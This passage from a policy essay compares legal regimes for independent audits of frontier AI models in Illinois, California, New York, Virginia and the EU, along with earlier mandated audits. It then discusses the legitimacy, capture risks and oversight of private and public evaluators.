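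AB 1405 has more force because, from 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The definition could include audits of hiring tools as well as frontier models. It probably excludes METR's measurements of what a model can do, because they don't assess legal compliance.

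Registration is closer to disclosure than to a licence. An auditor supplies its name, certifications, a description of its services and an account of the standards it uses, and nothing in the law makes it pass a test. The rules on conduct are much stricter:

- An auditor may not take a job that requires it to judge its own work for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
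- People working on an audit may not seek or discuss employment with the client.
- The team must together have the skills the audit needs.
- The report must describe the audit's limits, including material gaps in evidence or access.

The ban on job talks would have kept the METR assessor who was discussing a role at Anthropic from working on a covered audit of that company. But the legislature weakened the ban before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final one applies only during the work, so an auditor could start job talks the day after it ends.

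Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate, and it can remove an auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Removal would stop the firm from selling these audits in California. The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own, and the agency refers their violations to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation.

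California's rules may also conflict with those in Illinois. A registered auditor in California must keep for ten years the documents that support its conclusions, while Illinois lets a developer forbid an auditor from copying or keeping material. If a firm used one audit for both states, the auditor might lack the records California requires unless the developer relaxed its restrictions. Under AB 1405, the client receives the audit report and need not publish it or send it to the state.

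### Virginia and New York

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The study covers other states' approaches and the cost of a scheme, and has a budget of $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), a group that also sponsored SB 813. Transparency Coalition, another group that advises legislators, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

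New York came close to requiring audits before Illinois did. As introduced, its RAISE Act would have made large developers hire auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that an amendment removed this requirement before the final negotiations between the governor and the bill's sponsor. The NYU Stern Center says instead that the state first passed the requirement, then removed it under heavy industry influence. Either way, the law that the governor signed in December 2025 does not require audits.

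In May 2026, a New York senator tried to bring the requirement back with *S. 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill that would require a verifier to report each year on whether a developer follows its framework. The verifier would also have to say where the framework is too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public and officials conflict with the findings. These checks would address several weaknesses in the Illinois clause.

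The bill would let the state inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. From 2029, developers could still choose their verifiers, but only from those the state had accredited. The state could withdraw accreditation, and could also bar a verifier's staff from joining a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier.

### The EU code of practice

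The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives them one way to show they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined and has to show compliance in other ways.

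Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need experience of the risk in question, good information security, and a willingness to protect confidential material. Signatories must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission. This restriction makes it harder for a developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

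A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already had a suitable assessment. This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but shouldn't normally cover a new, more capable flagship.

The other exception applies when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, a developer could often claim this exception honestly. It could also make a failed search more likely by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse, such as a veto over publication.

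The AI Act gives the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties make the code's vague wording more important. For example, the Commission may have to decide whether the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 would count as adequate time.

Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, signatories must explain why. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. None of the American state laws gives officials an equivalent power to choose who evaluates a frontier model.

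### Federal proposals and the charge of capture

A federal audit requirement could replace the one in Illinois. The Illinois act lets a developer comply instead with a federal law or guidance document whose rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license IVOs, could qualify if Congress passes it.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. The California Assembly committee's analysis also describes rules that Anthropic proposed alongside the essay. Developers would regularly engage at least one evaluator,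 which would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and publish its own review. Subject to confidentiality rules, the evaluator could criticise the developer freely. It would have much more freedom to publish than METR had in most of its voluntary work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

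David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that a leading company may ask for rules that only it can afford to follow. A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion. Anthropic has also worked with outside evaluators for years, so it would have a head start in meeting rules based on that work.

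These costs seem too small to keep out a company that can already pay to train a frontier model. A power to block training would restrict Anthropic as much as its competitors, and possibly more if it were in the lead. Sacks's objection is stronger against the rules for who evaluates whom. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the developer would still pick its evaluator, and companies that had helped design the tests could shape what counts as passing. Congress could reduce this danger by adopting Amodei's safeguards but having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

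### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Access guaranteed | Who reads the full result | Who can discipline the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy | No body named |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (audits not required) | Company seeking the audit | Usually that company | None | That company | Government Operations Agency; the accountancy board for licensed accountants |
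| New York S. 10373 (bill) | Developer, from accredited verifiers after 2028 | Developer | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials; the state would set the level | Developer; the state on request | The state office that accredits |
| EU code of practice (voluntary to sign) | Developer | Not specified | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | Developer; the AI Office gets available reports | No body named |

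Illinois has enacted the only law that requires AI developers to hire an auditor, but the only enacted power to remove an auditor is California's. An Illinois developer could voluntarily choose an auditor from California's register, though neither state requires it, and that auditor would then risk losing its place on the register.

### How earlier mandated audits turned out

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that screen job applicants, but it has produced very few. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below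 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider who finds no audit report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

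Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have published nothing, since they could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. If half of all tools had ratios below 0.8 and only the other half had their results published, every published ratio would still be 0.8 or higher.

The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

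Companies should find it harder to avoid an audit in Illinois than in New York City by claiming an exemption. Illinois's criteria are computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a manager. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements it requires from 2027, so a missing audit report would be obvious. But developers write the framework they must follow, so a company could pass its audit by promising very little.

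The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what Illinois intends. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly audit of how they meet their duties, which include assessing risks to society. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and they published their first audit reports in late 2024. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor has a right to enter the platform's premises and see all relevant data.

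Platforms may remove confidential material from the published report, but they must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with reasons for the cuts. Illinois could copy this rule without making any trade secret public.

In these audits, one negative finding on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is less informative than readers might expect. Suppose an auditor checks 60 duties and a conscientious platform has a 97% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, the platform has only a 16% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A careless platform would get the same opinion, so readers have to look at the findings on each duty to distinguish the two. The Illinois test of "substantial" compliance has the opposite weakness, because an auditor can excuse a serious breach by treating it as an exception.

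The Commission investigates companies without waiting for auditors to find breaches. It opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and reached preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Illinois can sue a developer, but its act gives officials no explicit power to test a frontier model or inspect a developer's records.

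## Legitimacy and accountability

Illinois will give AI auditors a legal role from 2028, but a statute alone doesn't give people good reason to accept an auditor's judgement. Someone has to decide how much danger is tolerable, and most people exposed to that danger will have no say in who decides.

### Acceptance and the grounds for it

Scholars of organisations often treat legitimacy as a social fact, meaning that a body has it if people accept its role. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms. A body has pragmatic legitimacy when it serves its audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy when the audience approves of it, and cognitive legitimacy when people understand it or take it for granted. METR could have all three if developers benefit from its favourable reviews, legislators approve of its refusal of company money, and regular readers of system cards come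 to expect a paragraph from an outside tester.

Even Suchman's moral form describes what people approve of, not what deserves approval. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, separates being seen to meet stakeholders' expectations from actually meeting them. Investors thought Arthur Andersen met theirs until Enron collapsed. Legitimacy as a moral claim goes further, because it says that people ought to accept a body's judgements. That claim needs reasons, which usually come from three sources:

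- Authorisation and representation: the people affected, or a government that answers to them, gave the body its job and can take it away.
- Fair and open procedure: the body follows published rules, hears the parties and explains its decisions.
- Good results: its judgements are sound and leave people safer.

An evaluator's competence helps produce good results and its independence helps make the procedure fair, but neither gives it authorisation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested a program that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. ProPublica had no authorisation and needed none, because it published a measurement and left others to decide what to do about it.

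Unlike ProPublica, the New York City officials who enforced the law on hiring algorithms were authorised to do so, but they overlooked most of the possible violations that state auditors later found. Their authority did little for job applicants, although the city's residents could at least complain to elected politicians about the failure.

How much authorisation an evaluator needs depends on what it decides. Suppose an evaluator estimates that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 1.2% and speed up vaccine research. A skilled and unbiased evaluator is the right body to make that estimate, but its skill gives it no special claim to decide whether faster vaccine research is worth the extra risk.

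### The case against private evaluators

Critics can argue that private evaluators decide which dangers count, answer to their funders, and come from a narrow community, while the people affected by their decisions have no say. If a body that makes decisions for others needs their authorisation, or must at least answer to them, private evaluators would lack legitimacy however skilled and honest they were.

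Evaluators largely choose which risks count. Most evaluators of frontier models concentrate on catastrophic harms. When Kenya's government institute designed tasks for an international test in 2025, it chose fraud, phishing and impersonation. One evaluator's choice doesn't stop another from studying something else, but it matters more when a developer gives only a few outsiders access for a few days. Legislators can make part of the choice themselves, as Illinois did by defining catastrophic risk in its act.

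Private evaluators also answer to people the public didn't choose. Donors can stop supporting METR and investors can put pressure on Apollo Research, but someone harmed by a model can do neither. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital, and raises the question of whose vision researchers have in mind when they use the word "auditing".

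Expertise is a good answer to the complaint that evaluators come from a narrow community when the evaluator only measures something. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and airline passengers don't elect the engineers who inspect their aircraft. But those engineers work to safety limits that a public authority sets, and people at risk sometimes know things that the experts don't.

AI auditors have often neglected the people most at risk of harm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed people working on or around algorithmic audits. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving those most at risk, 19 said it was critical, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Client confidentiality may explain some of the gap.

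Evaluators can also reply that they publish their methods. Publication lets outsiders object, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer, and the objection may come after the model's release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria before seeing any results. They propose this mainly to prevent bias, but it would also let people challenge the choice of risks while there was still time to change it.

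A third reply is that no public body could do the work instead. This is true in most countries but less so in Britain and the United States, which have government institutes that test models. Where it is true, it justifies relying on private evaluators until a capable public body exists.

The remaining premise, that evaluators' decisions affect people who have no say in them, depends on what others do with the findings. METR cannot block a release, so its effect on the public is indirect. That effect would be much more direct if a government allowed or banned models based on METR's findings.

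The argument therefore works against a private evaluator that decides for society what risk is acceptable, but not against one that measures risk and publishes the results. METR's reviews do some of both. When METR agrees that a catastrophic risk is "low", it is partly estimating a probability and partly choosing a word that implies there is little to worry about. Stating the probability, even as a wide range, would leave more of that judgement to readers.

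### Who controls the test

Giving more people a part in evaluation doesn't necessarily give them control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint tests. Its framework, PAAI, examines power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, money and model access the test needs.

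| | Controls the infrastructure | Doesn't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | "Constrained independence": Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation's grant | "Dependent innovation": the AfroBench team tested models in 64 African languages with credits from two providers |
| **Doesn't design it** | "Execution without design": the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed | "Extractive collaboration": hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona |

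African teams that designed a test but depended on someone else's infrastructure had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from how they define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. The Barcelona study needed only one consumer-grade graphics processor, so more hardware alone would not have given the African hospitals control.

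Kenya's role in a July 2025 test of AI agents shows why control over scoring matters. Singapore and Britain led the test, while Kenyan researchers built the fraud tasks and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. The published reports do not record Kenya running any models, and the scoring used the lead institutes' automated tools, which were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili had little authority over the scoring, so wider representation might have improved the test's results as well as its fairness.

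Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs in any of the three joint tests, so national income doesn't fully explain who had control. Either country may have chosen its role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one kind of harm, including how to score it, and get direct access to the models.

Adan and colleagues have not yet applied PAAI to private evaluators in rich countries. METR designs its own tests, and its grants would count as resources it controls, but developers can withdraw access to unreleased models, so it would probably have only partial independence when testing those models. Adan and colleagues point out that PAAI does not measure legitimacy. An evaluator could do well on all four dimensions even if nobody had authorised it.

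People who have no control over official tests can sometimes run their own. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society groups are vital to oversight of AI in the EU. ProPublica's work supports this for systems already in use. Such audits are much harder to run on unreleased models, and none of the benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to one.

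### The case for public bodies

A government institute can have authorisation that private evaluators lack. Stein and colleagues make a different case for public bodies, based on who examines what in nine existing regimes. They rated each regime from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking claims, the sensitivity of the information and market concentration.

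| Regime | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 |
| Listed companies' accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| *Advanced AI* | *1.70 to 2.86* |

Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the ratings were high. In aviation, they help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

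Stein and colleagues drew a three-step rule from these cases. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. If the possible harm, the uncertainty, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If they are low, the second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. This favours private firms when there are many audits. The third step is to match each task to a suitable kind of auditor.

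The rule doesn't settle where frontier AI belongs, because estimates of its danger range from just above that of financial securities to beyond that of nuclear plants. Policymakers would have to agree on how dangerous AI is before deciding who should examine it, but they need the examinations partly to find that out. Existing regimes don't necessarily work well either. Private firms did most of the rating of securities before 2008, with disastrous results.

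A serious objection to public bodies is that politicians can control them. A minister who wants a national champion to succeed can cut an institute's funding or replace its leaders. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC replaced the leaders of the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. A government is also authorised only by its own citizens, so British voters have some influence over the UK's AISI, while Kenyans who use the same models have none.

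Governments may also lack the capacity to audit AI themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, but this estimate is very rough. They scaled the staff of each regulator in other industries to match an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This raised the figure for nuclear cybersecurity from 40 people to at least 1,250 and lowered the figure for medical devices from 1,200 to at most 200.

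Splitting the work would reduce both problems. Private evaluators could collect evidence about what a model does, while a public body decided how much risk was acceptable and whether the evidence met that limit. The public body would need fewer staff, and private evaluators would no longer make the decision they are least authorised to make. The public body would still need enough technical staff to repeat some tests itself. Otherwise, it would depend on private evaluators much as Kenya depended on the lead institutes.

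### When an audit misleads

A weak audit can be worse than none because it provides false assurance. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", which allows a company to "claim credit without doing the work".

An audit can draw criticism even when the auditor is not at fault. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an outside firm, ORCAA, to audit its product. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and placing the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

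A hypothetical example shows how much credit a company can gain when a customer mistakes a weak audit for a strong one. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. A strong audit passes 95% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones, while a weak audit passes everyone. A developer that passes the strong audit has about a 90% chance of being careful, compared with 50% for one that passes the weak audit. The customer therefore overestimates the chance that the developer is careful by about 40 percentage points.

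Careful developers also lose. If customers learn that half of all audits are weak but can't tell which, they should put the chance at about 64% for any developer that passes. A careful developer then gains much less from paying for a strong audit and may buy a cheap one instead.

Audit-washing becomes more likely when the standard is vague. For *Going pro?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance or knew it well. One complained that a company could meet some requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, with very little work or an enormous amount.

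The problem is also more likely when the company controls what readers see. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, found that clients in other industries could conceal findings behind non-disclosure agreements. Readers who expect too much make the problem worse. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before being sold.

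Frontier AI meets most of these conditions, but that doesn't mean audits should wait for perfect standards. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed were divided. Some thought that imperfect standards, such as New York City's rules on hiring algorithms, at least made audits normal. Others feared that even short-term use of such standards would reduce auditing to a symbolic exercise. An early audit seems unlikely to do much harm if the auditor states prominently what it left out and the audit gives the developer no legal protection. Evaluators can also discourage developers from overstating an evaluation, as METR did when it asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 an audit.

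### Who checks the evaluators

In 2022, outsiders could check very little of what AI auditors did. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors to share their work. Seven linked to documentation and four linked to results, although 82% favoured some publication in principle. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. Most of the auditors surveyed worked on products such as hiring software, so these figures are a historical baseline for AI auditing in general. METR and Apollo Research publish much more than the auditors in the survey did.

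The same survey found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Better auditors would not solve that problem, which is a reason to require developers to respond publicly to each recommendation.

The survey's respondents ranked accreditation, an obvious way to check evaluators, among the lowest of 13 policy options. Three years later, nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that some form of accreditation or certification would help. The two groups differ too much for this to show that opinion in the field had changed. The 2025 interviewees disagreed about who should run such a scheme, and many suggested their own organisation. They generally wanted a government or national accreditation body to support it, and two wanted regulators to punish malpractice.

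A certificate is useful only if clients can tell a demanding certificate from one that only looks impressive. Certificates can also go out of date. One person told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An evaluator accredited for chatbots in 2024 might therefore know little about testing a developer's internal agents now.

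Peer review could catch errors that accreditation misses. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. For example, METR and another evaluator could each review the unredacted version of a risk report without seeing the other's conclusions. If they disagreed, readers could see how much the result depended on the reviewer. Agreement would be less informative if the two evaluators had similar training and assumptions. The developer would also have to give a second team access.

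Legal liability works best for factual mistakes, since a court can decide whether an auditor looked at the logs it claimed to have checked. It would be less effective at deterring carelessness about catastrophes, because few evaluators could pay the damages. METR's $71 million in recent funding commitments is about 7% of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under the Illinois act. The threat of financial ruin might make evaluators more careful, but it might also make them refuse the most important work.

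Outsiders can use an evaluator's published track record to judge it without relying on a court or regulator. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people to name the best auditors, everyone named by several respondents had published at least one audit. Publication seems to build trust, but it also makes people better known. Two of those named, Raji and Buolamwini, also co-wrote the survey.

An official overseer could strengthen all of these checks. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that, like the PCAOB, would set standards, inspect audits and punish violations. Government approval of its standards would give it public authorisation, and its non-profit status would let it pay more than government salaries. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and run a public tracker of each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit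 conclusions.

Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that assess the quality of audits. AI companies should probably not pay the watchdogs directly, because a watchdog that relied on their money would have the same conflict of interest as an auditor that relied on its client's fees.

The overseer would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues would give it several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and would let several governments appoint and remove board members. If three governments each chose three members of a nine-person board, a government that replaced all its appointees would still control only a third of the seats. But the board could deadlock when governments disagreed, and countries with leading developers have the least reason to share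 control. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, even though it sets up no overseer.

Board members from outside the two industries might not represent the people most exposed to AI's risks, since an insurance executive, for example, would qualify. The overseer could reserve some seats for representatives of countries that use frontier models but don't build them, and give those members authority over some of the standards.
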